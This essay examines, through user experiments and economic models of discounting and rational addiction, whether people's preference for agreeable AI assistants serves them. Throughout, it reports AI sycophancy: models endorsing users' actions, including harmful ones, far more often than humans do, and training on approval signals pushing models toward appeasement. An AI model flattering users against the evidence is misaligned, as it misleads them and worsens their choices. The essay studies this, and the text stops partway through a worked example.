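# Whether a preference for agreeable AI is rational demand or a self-control failure

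## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, comment on drafts and give personal advice, and they tend to side with the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Users seem to like it, or at least to dislike its absence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people rated an assistant told to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for more sycophancy than a standard model already supplies.

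Suppose a user tries two assistants and keeps the one that affirms them. The user may have weighed the pleasure of affirmation against the risk of bad advice and decided the pleasure was worth the risk. Or the user may be like a smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit and smokes on Monday. We can't tell which from the choice alone. Economists have argued for decades over the same ambiguity in smoking, drinking and other habits, and have modeled the conditions under which such a choice serves the person making it. The answer matters beyond the individual user because developers train assistants partly on what users choose.

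### Agreeable AI, warmth and deserved agreement

An agreeable AI is one that affirms the user's views, actions or self-image more than the evidence warrants. A frank answer gives the assistant's best judgment even where it contradicts the user. An assistant that praises a good business plan is not agreeable in this sense, because the praise is warranted.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this idea into a test. A response meets it when three conditions all hold: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the response shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy or scrutiny, for instance because the assistant leaves out a correction the user needed. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not meet the test on their own.

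A reply's manner can even be at odds with its substance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the assistant would otherwise judge bad. The assistant might acknowledge what the user sees in the poem and then describe its flaws, which is warm and frank. It might instead reply "I like the poem", which is curt and agreeable.

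For questions of fact, researchers can check whether agreement is deserved. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests only cases where a model correctly answers a neutrally worded question, so ignorance can't explain any later agreement with a user's false claim. Personal advice has no set of correct answers to check against, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare assistants with human judges in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They call excessive affirmation of the user as a person social sycophancy. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user's literal statement but still flatters the user. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish sycophancy from factual error because a sycophantic response can be accurate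 and still be aimed at pleasing the user.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* About 94 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about whether a gentle tone or softened criticism counts as sycophancy. The definition also affects how models rank. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that assesses validation and indirectness in advice.

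A loose measure could also count a liking for good manners as a liking for agreement. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments in a more receptive style, the comments scored as more sycophantic, although the verdict on the user's conduct stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases. More careful experiments separate tone from agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied friendliness of tone separately from affirmation and found that affirmation, but not tone, changed people's judgments of their own conduct. The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave every assistant the same instructions on tone and varied only how it responded to the user's views.

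Even so, warmth and agreeableness are hard to separate in practice. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

### Approval signals

An approval signal is any sign that a user likes a response, when developers use it to train or select models. Examples include a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, and a return visit. Developers use these signals to fit a second model, called a reward model or preference model, that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also skip the reward model and keep whichever version of the assistant brings more users back.

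If people tend to approve of agreement, the assistant will learn to agree. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on testing models for sycophancy, cites earlier work in which preference models gave extra weight to answers that matched users' beliefs. Cheng and colleagues think that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models toward appeasement. Whether that is a training fault or good service depends on how closely users' approval matches their interests.

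### What a choice reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a practice called revealed preference. Someone who takes one option when another was available at no greater cost is said to prefer the first. An advantage of this method is that people don't have to describe their own wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), two AI agents chose among lotteries for each participant, one using instructions the participant had written and the other using the participant's past choices. Past choices worked better on average, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words.

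Showing that people choose something does not show that it is good for them. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Their evidence comes from retirement saving at four companies that changed their enrollment rules. Six months after hire, between 25 and 43 percent of employees had joined the savings plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 percent when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Employees were free to join or stay out under both rules. If their behavior revealed their interests, joining would have been wrong for most employees under the first rule and right for nearly all of them under the second, which is hard to believe.

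Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which such gaps are likely. At least two of them, delayed consequences and limited personal experience, seem to fit advice from an AI assistant. Experience is limited because a user who follows flattering advice about a quarrel, for example, will rarely find out how frank advice would have worked.

The same gap can mislead a company with good intentions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may assume the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their mathematical model, a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still make them worse off, because it treats time spent as proof of enjoyment.

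This means that we need an argument to conclude that an AI assistant is good for users because they chose it, but it doesn't show that their choices are mistaken. In lecture slides, Laibson (2010), an economist who works on self-control, calls equating what people choose with what is good for them "a philosophical position".

### Discounting, and an example in numbers

An agreeable answer tends to please at once and do its damage later, so any assessment has to put present and future on one scale. The standard method is exponential discounting. Each period of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by the same number, the discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1. If *u*₀ is the satisfaction a person gets this week, *u*₁ next week's and so on, the total value of a course of action is

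*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …

Suppose a user asks whether an angry email to a colleague is justified. Compared with a frank answer, an agreeable one gives the user 6 more units of satisfaction today but 8 fewer next week, because the user sends the email and regrets it. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, the agreeable answer has a net value of 6 − (0.95 × 8) = −1.6, so a patient planner declines it. If the later loss is only 5 units, the net value is 6 − (0.95 × 5) = +1.25, and the same planner accepts. The planner is indifferent when the loss is about 6.3 units.

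A discount factor of 0.95 a week is rather impatient. It compounds to about 0.07 over a year, whereas Beshears and colleagues put the discount rate that households reveal through their saving at around 5 percent a year. The verdicts do not depend on this impatience, because anyone more patient than the planner in the example would also decline at a cost of 8 and accept at a cost of 5.

Under exponential discounting, the passage of time alone never changes a decision. A week beforehand, the agreeable answer with a cost of 8 is worth (0.95 × 6) − (0.95² × 8), or −1.52. That is slightly closer to zero than its value at the moment of choice, but still negative, so a planner who intends to ask for the frank answer will still want it when the moment comes.

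An observer, such as a company reading its usage data, sees none of these numbers. It sees which answer the user picked.

| User | Actual cost next week | Weekly discount factor | Value of the agreeable answer as the user reckons it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient planner | 8 | 0.95 | 6 − 7.6 = −1.6 | Frank |
| Patient planner, smaller cost | 5 | 0.95 | 6 − 4.75 = +1.25 | Agreeable |
| Impatient planner | 8 | 0.70 | 6 − 5.6 = +0.4 | Agreeable |
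| Patient planner who wrongly expects a cost of 2 | 8 | 0.95 | 6 − 1.9 = +4.1 | Agreeable |

Three of the four users pick the agreeable answer, and a thumbs-up from each would look the same. One gains by the choice, one gains only if we accept a steep discount on what happens next week, and one is mistaken about the facts.

### Rational choice and self-control failure

The impatient planner in the table counts as rational in the economists' sense. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) define rationality as "a consistent plan to maximize utility over time". They call this a weak concept because it allows heavy discounting of the future. The impatient planner would pick the agreeable answer even a week in advance, so the plan is consistent, though an outsider may still think it unwise. Becker and Murphy ask whether someone who largely neglects the future deserves to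 be called rational, and Beshears and colleagues doubt that even a perfectly steady discount rate must be respected as a guide to a person's interests.

A self-control failure, by contrast, is a choice that goes against what the same person would choose in advance or on calm reflection. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The person facing it gives everything after today half weight and does not discount otherwise. In advance, both the effort and the benefit get half weight, so the task looks worth doing (−2 + 3 = +1). On the day itself, the effort counts in full while the benefit still gets half weight, so the total falls to −4 + 3 = −1 and the person drops the plan, although the task has not changed.

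A harmful habit is therefore not by itself a self-control failure. Becker and Murphy call an addiction harmful when past consumption lowers a person's later well-being or earnings, and they argue that even strong addictions are usually rational. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) explain that, in this theory, people recognize that the good is addictive but may still take it up because the gains exceed the costs, including future addiction. Becker and Murphy answer the objection that real addicts are often miserable by arguing that people often become addicted because something, such as a divorce or a death, has already made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the good. A lonely user who leans on an affirming chatbot could fit that description. Evidence that agreeable AI worsens people's decisions, or that they keep coming back to it, therefore does not settle whether their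 choice is rational or a self-control failure.

The difference matters for policy, and economists express it with the term internality. An externality is harm to other people, while an internality is harm that people do to their later selves and ignore when choosing. A user who takes the agreeable answer without considering next week imposes an internality of 8 units. A planner who foresees a harm of 5 units and accepts it imposes none, because the planner has already counted it. On the rational account, according to Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the best government regulation of addictive goods depends only on the harm those goods do to others. Internalities would add a reason to protect people from their own choices. Agreeable AI may raise both concerns, since the angry email also harms the colleague who receives it.

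### The candidate explanations

Economists offer three models of habitual consumption that could explain why a user keeps choosing agreeable AI. In rational addiction, past affirmation makes further affirmation more valuable, and the user foresees this but continues because the total benefits outweigh the total drawbacks. In present bias, the user gives extra weight to immediate benefits and so picks an agreeable answer they would have rejected if deciding a week in advance. In cue-triggered choice, a cue, perhaps a recent quarrel, triggers the choice before the user weighs any drawbacks.

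Two further explanations involve no addiction. The user may mistake agreement for accuracy and expect no downside later. Cheng and colleagues provide some support for this, as their participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Or the user may enjoy being affirmed, know roughly what the downsides are, and consider them acceptable.

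## How much users prefer agreeable AI

All of these explanations assume that people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Experiments support this only in some comparisons. People like an agreeing assistant better than one that opposes them, and on personal matters a majority also pick it over less agreeable alternatives. But when researchers make an ordinary assistant even more agreeable, people like it no better, and perhaps slightly less.

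### How agreeable ordinary assistants already are

To interpret that last result, we need to know how agreeable an ordinary assistant is. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. They found that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did.

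On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the reported gap between them and the models was 48 percent. The wording is ambiguous, so the models endorsed either about 58 percent of actions, if the gap is relative (39 × 1.48), or about 87 percent, if it is in percentage points (39 + 48).

The 49 percent figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives those differences in percentage points, from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases and the humans in none. Stanford University (2026) describes the 49 percent as an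 average over the advice and Reddit prompts, which fits gaps of 48 and 51 points. On the advice questions, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did, so the headline makes the gap sound smaller than it is.

However, two details of the method make the gap look larger. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The rates on the advice questions, including the 87 percent, leave out the many responses that took no clear side. Only 885 responses remained for the median model.

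Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message stated a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model raised more considerations in favor of the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend in this imbalance among models released since 2024.

### Compared with an assistant that disagrees

Users prefer agreement most when the alternative is an assistant that takes the other side. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where a Reddit forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

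Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the affirming assistant more, by 6 to 8 percent on competence and 6 to 9 percent on integrity, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. These percentages compare average ratings, not the number of people who would return. In the live chats, the 13 percent difference was 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

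In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the replies were the same. Being told the adviser was human raised participants' willingness to return by 0.67 points, while a reply that took their side raised it somewhat more, by 0.96 points.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming assistant were 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the other participants.

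The instructions for the live chats suggest that users' preference for the agreeable chatbot is partly a dislike of being condemned rather than a taste for agreement. Cheng and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second version is not frank in the sense used here, since a frank adviser would sometimes conclude that the user was right. The researchers left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

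In the experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of a one-sided choice of facts. Validation mainly explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, while the one-sided facts mainly explained why their attitudes became more extreme and more certain. This suggests an assistant could present facts more evenly and still keep much of what people enjoy about agreement.

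Naveed and Fain tested a gentler kind of disagreement. They instructed one version of a model, which they called objective, to judge claims on their merits, disagree respectfully where appropriate, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They assigned each of 200 people to this version, the unmodified model or one of two sycophantic versions, and asked them to discuss content moderation on social media, the four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the unmodified model on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust.

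People seem to rate an assistant lower for disagreeing with them even when it has been instructed to be polite, although Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants minded the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it. This seems to conflict with what people say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing their expectations of AI.

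People can also recognize the benefits of an assistant they like less. Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem they cared about with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its default form. Lee (2026) describes the results in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages that developed their own thinking further, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort.

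### Compared with an impartial assistant

If people prefer an agreeable assistant to a neutral one, they are not just avoiding criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used a neutral assistant for comparison. A model wrote each reply without instructions to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language.

In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a neutral assistant or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic group rated their assistant higher on emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and on recognition of their worth and strengths, by 0.73. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread, and researchers often call a difference of about half a standard deviation medium-sized.) They were also more certain afterward about what to do, by 0.39 standard deviations.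 The two groups did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives.

In another experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, labeled only A, B and C, in random order. They exchanged three rounds of messages with each and then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order made a detectable difference.

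People who picked the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best. They also found their assistant easier to talk to than people who picked the challenging one found theirs, but were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

This is the best evidence that people want affirmation for its own sake, since participants had tried the alternatives and did not base their choice on the quality of the advice. But 45.4 percent wanted something less agreeable. Participants also exchanged only three rounds of messages, enough for little more than a first impression, though in a three-week study by the same team, people felt more understood as they used the AI more.

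### Compared with the ordinary assistant

Making an assistant more agreeable than ordinary ones already are doesn't seem to make people like it much more. In Hall and Hart's experiment, according to Lee, people liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, enjoyed the conversation about as much, and thought about as hard.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the unmodified model and either sycophantic version. The more sycophantic version was instructed to agree even when that made it less accurate. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the unmodified model 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Participants rated the unmodified and strongly sycophantic versions about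 equally, but their conversations were about policy opinions and gave them little chance to catch such errors.

This study had about 50 people per version, and its estimates have margins of error of roughly a quarter of a point, so it could easily have missed a small preference. The unmodified model also scored 4.41 out of 5 on satisfaction, which left little room for a more agreeable version to score higher.

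Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger test. They recruited 1,510 adults in the United States and gave each one ten tasks from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to contribute to a common fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after chatting for a few minutes with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with a version that had one extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Every participant went through all three conditions.

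The extra instruction raised the share of considerations that supported the user's leaning from 62 to 77 percent. But participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. After each chat, participants also said whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. On average they kept the same one 65 percent of the time, and the extra sycophancy lowered that rate by 1.5 percentage points.

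These effects are very small, and the last one is only marginally significant. Its standard error is 0.8 points, so the plausible range runs from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that people dislike extra agreement, but good evidence that they have no large preference for it, at least in tasks like these. The underlying model mattered more. People were over 5 points more likely to keep a chatbot running on the newer GPT-5.2 than one on GPT-4o.

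### Agreement that does not push people further

Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict what would happen in their experiment's tasks, 82 percent expected agreeable advice to push people further in the direction they already favored, but the opposite happened.

Researchers compared the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions. In a task about sharing money with a stranger, for example, they compared how much was finally sent by people who leaned toward sending a lot and by people who leaned toward sending little or nothing. Across all tasks, the gap between the two groups was about 1.03 standard deviations when people decided without AI. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a drop of about a fifth. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, it was about the same as with no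 chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the ordinary assistant favors the user's side but still mentions things the user had overlooked. Consistent with this, people's errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they used it. Extra sycophancy had the opposite effect and roughly canceled the effect on choices.

Alternatively, participants may have had no objection to the extra agreement and rated the more sycophantic version lower because the agreement displaced information they wanted. If so, we can infer little from the result about how people would respond to a version that was more affirming but equally informative.

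The finding does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that an affirming assistant made people more sure of themselves than a disapproving one did. They had no group that went without AI, so they could not compare either assistant's effect with that of no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that agreement may have stronger effects when the topic is closer to a person's identity or self-regard.

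### Whether the topic is personal

Differences in topic could explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. The clearest preferences for agreement come from people discussing their own conflicts, relationships and worries, where an affirming reply is also a favorable judgment of them. Someone deciding how much to bid for a bag of coffee has less at stake in being told they are right. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were also more likely to ask for AI help on tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely on moral ones, so they may have wanted information rather than agreement.

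Hall and Hart's result suggests that topic alone does not explain the preference for agreeable AI. Their participants discussed relationship problems, about as personal a subject as any in these experiments, yet the validating chatbot had no clear advantage over the default one. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed public policy and still rated the objective version lower. In both studies, participants preferred the agreeable chatbot to one that disagreed, but not to an ordinary assistant. The comparison chatbot therefore seems to matter more than the topic, though an experiment that varied both would be needed to settle this.

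### Ratings, intentions and choices

The experiments also measure preference in different ways. Ratings record how people felt about a conversation, stated intentions record what they expect to do, and choices commit them, if only slightly, to an option.

| Experiment | Topic | More agreeable assistant | Compared with | Kind of evidence | Result for the more agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
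| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Own past conflict | Affirming | Disapproving | Rating and stated intention | Quality up 0.46 and return up 0.61, on seven-point scales |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Own relationship problem | Validating | Challenging | Rating and stated intention | People liked it more and were keener to use it again |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Own relationship problem | Validating | Default | Rating | About the same |
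| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Default | Objective | Rating | Satisfaction up 0.64 on a five-point scale |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Two sycophantic versions | Default | Rating | No significant difference |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Own situation | Sycophantic | Neutral and challenging | Pick after trying all three | 54.6 percent picked it |
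| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | More sycophantic than usual | Default | Choice that counted for 1 percent of participants | People kept it 1.5 points less often |

Only the last row involves a choice with consequences, and they were slight. For a randomly selected 1 percent of participants, one of their answers determined which chatbot they got for a later conversation. Even so, participants had no reason to answer untruthfully. They chose between the chatbot they had just used and an unknown one, which is a less direct comparison than choosing between two assistants they had both tried. The 500 people who tried three assistants did compare them directly, but the paper describes no later conversation that depended on their pick.

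The only experiment with a real choice used a comparison in which ratings also show no preference, so the table does not support the conclusion that people praise agreeable AI in surveys but lose interest when the choice is real. Conlon and Schwardmann's ratings and choices agree with each other.

One experiment suggests that users' ratings may not match their behavior. Naveed and Fain let people decide how long to talk, up to seven rounds. People were less satisfied with the objective version but did not end their conversations with it sooner. They averaged 3.57 exchanges with it and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, and the differences among the four versions were not significant. Some may have kept talking in order to argue. None of these experiments tracked which assistant people used afterward, so claims about what keeps users coming back still rest mostly on what people say they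 would do.

### A preferred middle level of agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the economists' term for the amount of something beyond which a person would rather not have more. A simple formula shows how this could reconcile the results. Let *a* be how much an assistant agrees with the user, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let *a*\* be the level the user likes best. The user's satisfaction is then

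*S*(*a*) = *S*\* − *k*(*a* − *a*\*)²

where *S*\* is satisfaction at the preferred level and *k* sets how quickly it falls away on either side.

Suppose, for illustration, that the preferred level is 7 and *k* is 0.04. A disapproving assistant at level 2 lowers the user's satisfaction by 0.04 × 25 = 1 point. A neutral assistant at level 5 lowers it by 0.16 points, an ordinary one at level 7 doesn't lower it, and an extra-agreeable one at level 8 lowers it by 0.04 points. With this same user, an experimenter who compared levels 7 and 2 would report a strong preference for agreement, while one who compared levels 8 and 7 would report a slight dislike of it.

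When an assistant is already close to the level of agreement users prefer, even a noticeable change in agreement makes little difference to their satisfaction. This would explain why ratings barely changed when Conlon and Schwardmann raised the share of supporting considerations by 15 points.

Ordinary assistants may be rated near the top because companies have already tuned their models to users' taste, an explanation that Conlon and Schwardmann note fits their results. If companies used approval signals to do this, we would expect little demand for more agreement, because users already get about as much as they like. A flat response to extra agreement therefore doesn't show that users are indifferent to it. It also doesn't show that the preferred level is good for them, because they give their ratings right after the conversation, before they have, for example, sent an angry email and seen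 what happens.

Other shapes would fit the data nearly as well. Satisfaction might rise with agreement and then level off rather than fall, and a drop of 1.5 points with a margin of about the same size can hardly rule that out. The average could also hide large differences between people, with some users wanting much more agreement and others much less. The split among the 500 people who tried three styles suggests that tastes do vary. A direct test would vary agreement in small steps for the same people and topics, much as Kirk and colleagues have varied how strongly an assistant seeks a relationship with its user. It would also have to run long enough to show whether the preferred level changes, since people who get used to affirmation may come to want more of it.

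## Rational addiction as an account of agreeable AI

If getting used to affirmation makes people want more of it, choosing an agreeable assistant today changes what the user will want next month. Becker and Murphy built their model for choices of this kind, and it assumes that people foresee their own habits. They thought people get addicted to work, music, television and other people, as well as drugs. Applying the model to agreeable answers from an AI assistant would extend it further.

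### Satisfaction and the habit stock

In the model, a person's satisfaction at any time depends on three things:

*u* = *u*(*y*, *c*, *H*)

Here *c* is current consumption of the habit-forming good and *y* is consumption of everything else. *H* is the habit stock, a running total of past consumption that fades over time. For agreeable AI, *c* could be the number of agreeable answers a user gets in a week, and *H* how accustomed the user has become to affirmation. In weekly steps, the stock follows the rule

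*H*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)*H*ₜ + *c*ₜ

where *d* is the share that fades each week. If *d* is 0.2 and the user gets four agreeable answers a week, the stock levels off at 20, because a fifth of 20 is 4. If the user then stops, about half of the stock is gone after three weeks.

In Becker and Murphy's model, things other than past use can also change the stock. A stressful event can add to it directly, so two people who have never used a good can differ in how inclined they are to start. People can also spend money or effort to reduce the stock. A user of an agreeable assistant might do this by occasionally asking a blunt friend for an opinion.

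In a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past consumption lowers the satisfaction from a given amount of consumption, which is called tolerance. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later. It can occur alongside tolerance because a larger stock can also raise the gain from consuming one more unit. A user who hears praise every day may come to find the praise less satisfying and a plain answer harsher. The user is then worse off with either answer, but the choice depends on the difference between them, which has grown.

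### The full price of a free answer

A planner compares the gain from an agreeable answer with its full price, which is the market price plus the value of everything the answer will do later through the habit stock. Suppose each unit of stock costs the user *h* units of wellbeing a week. One extra answer adds a unit to next week's stock, of which 1 − *d* remains the week after, and so on. With the discount factor δ, the later cost adds up to

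δ*h* + δ²(1 − *d*)*h* + … = δ*h* / (1 − δ(1 − *d*))

With *h* = 0.1, *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, this comes to about 0.40. Even if the assistant is free, a planner would ask for an agreeable answer only if it was worth more than 0.40 units of satisfaction today. For an impatient planner with a discount factor of 0.70, the threshold is only 0.16.

Becker and Murphy expect impatient people to consume more of harmful goods, because such people give less weight to later harm. They also expect higher consumption when a harmful habit fades quickly, because each unit does its damage for a shorter time. With a beneficial habit such as jogging, the later effects lower the full price instead of raising it, so Becker and Murphy expect joggers to be unusually patient.

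### When past affirmation leads to more

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now raises their consumption later, a property known as adjacent complementarity. Past consumption can make the next unit more enjoyable without having this effect, because it may also make that unit more harmful, and a person who plans ahead takes both into account.

In the version of the model that they solve exactly, the condition is

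(σ + 2*d*)*g* > *m*

where σ is the discount rate (about 0.05 a week for a discount factor of 0.95), *g* is how much an extra unit of stock raises the gain from one more answer, and *m* is how much it raises the harm done by the next unit of stock. The full price climbs as the habit grows, but it climbs less for people who discount the future heavily and for habits that fade fast. This is why σ and *d* appear on the side that favors addiction.

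If *d* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.1, the left side is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. If *m* is 0.03, a user who gets more affirmation this week will want more next week. If *m* is 0.06, the user enjoys each further answer more than before but still cuts back, because the damage grows faster than the enjoyment. An impatient user with a discount factor of 0.70 has a discount rate of about 0.36, which raises the left side to 0.076, so that user becomes addicted even when *m* is 0.06.

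So the same assistant could be addictive for one person and not for another. Becker and Murphy say as much about liquor and gambling.

### Tipping points and quitting cold turkey

When adjacent complementarity is strong, a small difference in starting stock can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose again that a fifth of the stock fades each week, and that the user's best plan is to get 0.22*H* − 0.2 agreeable answers a week, where *H* is the stock. At a stock of 10, the user gets 2 answers, which exactly replace what fades. At a stock of 11, the user gets 2.22 answers while only 2.2 units fade, so the stock grows and consumption grows with it. At a stock of 9, the user gets 1.78 answers while 1.8 units fade, so both fall toward zero. Economists call the balance at 10 an unstable steady state.

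With a tipping point of this kind, a temporary event can have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up heroin or alcohol under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most of those addicted to drugs quit after coming home, but some had built up enough of a habit to continue. A user who turns to an affirming chatbot during a divorce might likewise pass the tipping point and keep using it after the distress eases.

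The upward drift is slow, though. In the example, the distance from the tipping point grows by 2 percent a week, so it doubles in about 35 weeks. Becker and Murphy's solution also implies that, in this version of the model, the distance cannot grow faster than half the discount rate, which is 2.5 percent a year for someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year. If patient users became heavily dependent within a month, this drift would be too slow to explain it. Another possible explanation within the model is that they were climbing toward a high but stable level of use.

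The model can produce such a stable level if complementarity weakens as the stock grows. Consumption then moves away from the tipping point, toward either zero or the high level, and few people stay in between. Becker and Murphy think cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern, but alcohol fits it less well because many drinkers are not addicted. If agreeable AI were strongly addictive in their sense, we would expect usage data to show one cluster of people who get very little affirmation from assistants and another who get a great deal.

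The theory of rational addiction also explains why people often quit strong addictions abruptly, or "cold turkey". If present and future consumption complement each other strongly enough, moderate use is never the best plan. High consumption now makes sense only if more will follow, so a person who plans to stop has little reason to continue in the meantime. A small rise in price or a minor event can therefore take someone from heavy use to none. On this account, a person needs no special willpower to accept severe short-term discomfort for a larger long-term gain.

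However, abrupt quitting would be weak evidence of addiction to an AI assistant. A user can switch to a franker assistant, or tell the current one to be frank, in a single step, so even someone with no habit would tend to stop abruptly.

### Where the fit is doubtful

Many assistants are free, and subscribers often pay the same monthly fee however many questions they ask. The concept of a full price still applies, but researchers can't use changes in market price to measure how users respond to it. They would have to study responses to other changes, such as a message limit, a waiting time, or a developer's announcement that it will withdraw an agreeable model on a certain date.

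Users also have less control over how much agreement they get than smokers have over how many cigarettes they smoke. Users choose what to ask, but the assistant's training largely determines how agreeable the answers are. They can change this by switching assistants or writing instructions, but only if they can tell that an answer is agreeable. Someone who mistakes flattery for an honest assessment can't plan how much of it to consume.

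A more basic problem is that the harm may not depend on a habit. If an assistant approves an angry email and the user sends it, the email does as much damage the first time as the fiftieth. A planner would include that damage in the full price, but the damage doesn't make the user want more agreement next week. In the condition above, *g* would be zero, so no discount rate could make the user addicted, and agreeable AI would be an ordinary product whose harm comes later.

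To apply the rational addiction model, we need evidence that past affirmation raises the gain from further affirmation. The three-week study offers some support, since people felt more understood the more they used an AI, but feeling understood is not the same as wanting more agreement.

### A two-week example

Suppose a user has just had a quarrel. An agreeable answer is worth 2 units more to the user this week than a frank one, but it lowers their wellbeing next week by 3 units, perhaps because the quarrel drags on and criticism has become harder to take. Next week will be calmer. Another agreeable answer would then be worth 1 unit less than a frank one if the user had no habit, but 2 units more if they had the habit.

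A planner with a weekly discount factor of 0.95 looks ahead. If they start, they will want the second agreeable answer too, so next week comes to −3 + 2 = −1. Starting is therefore worth

2 + 0.95 × (−3 + 2) = +1.05

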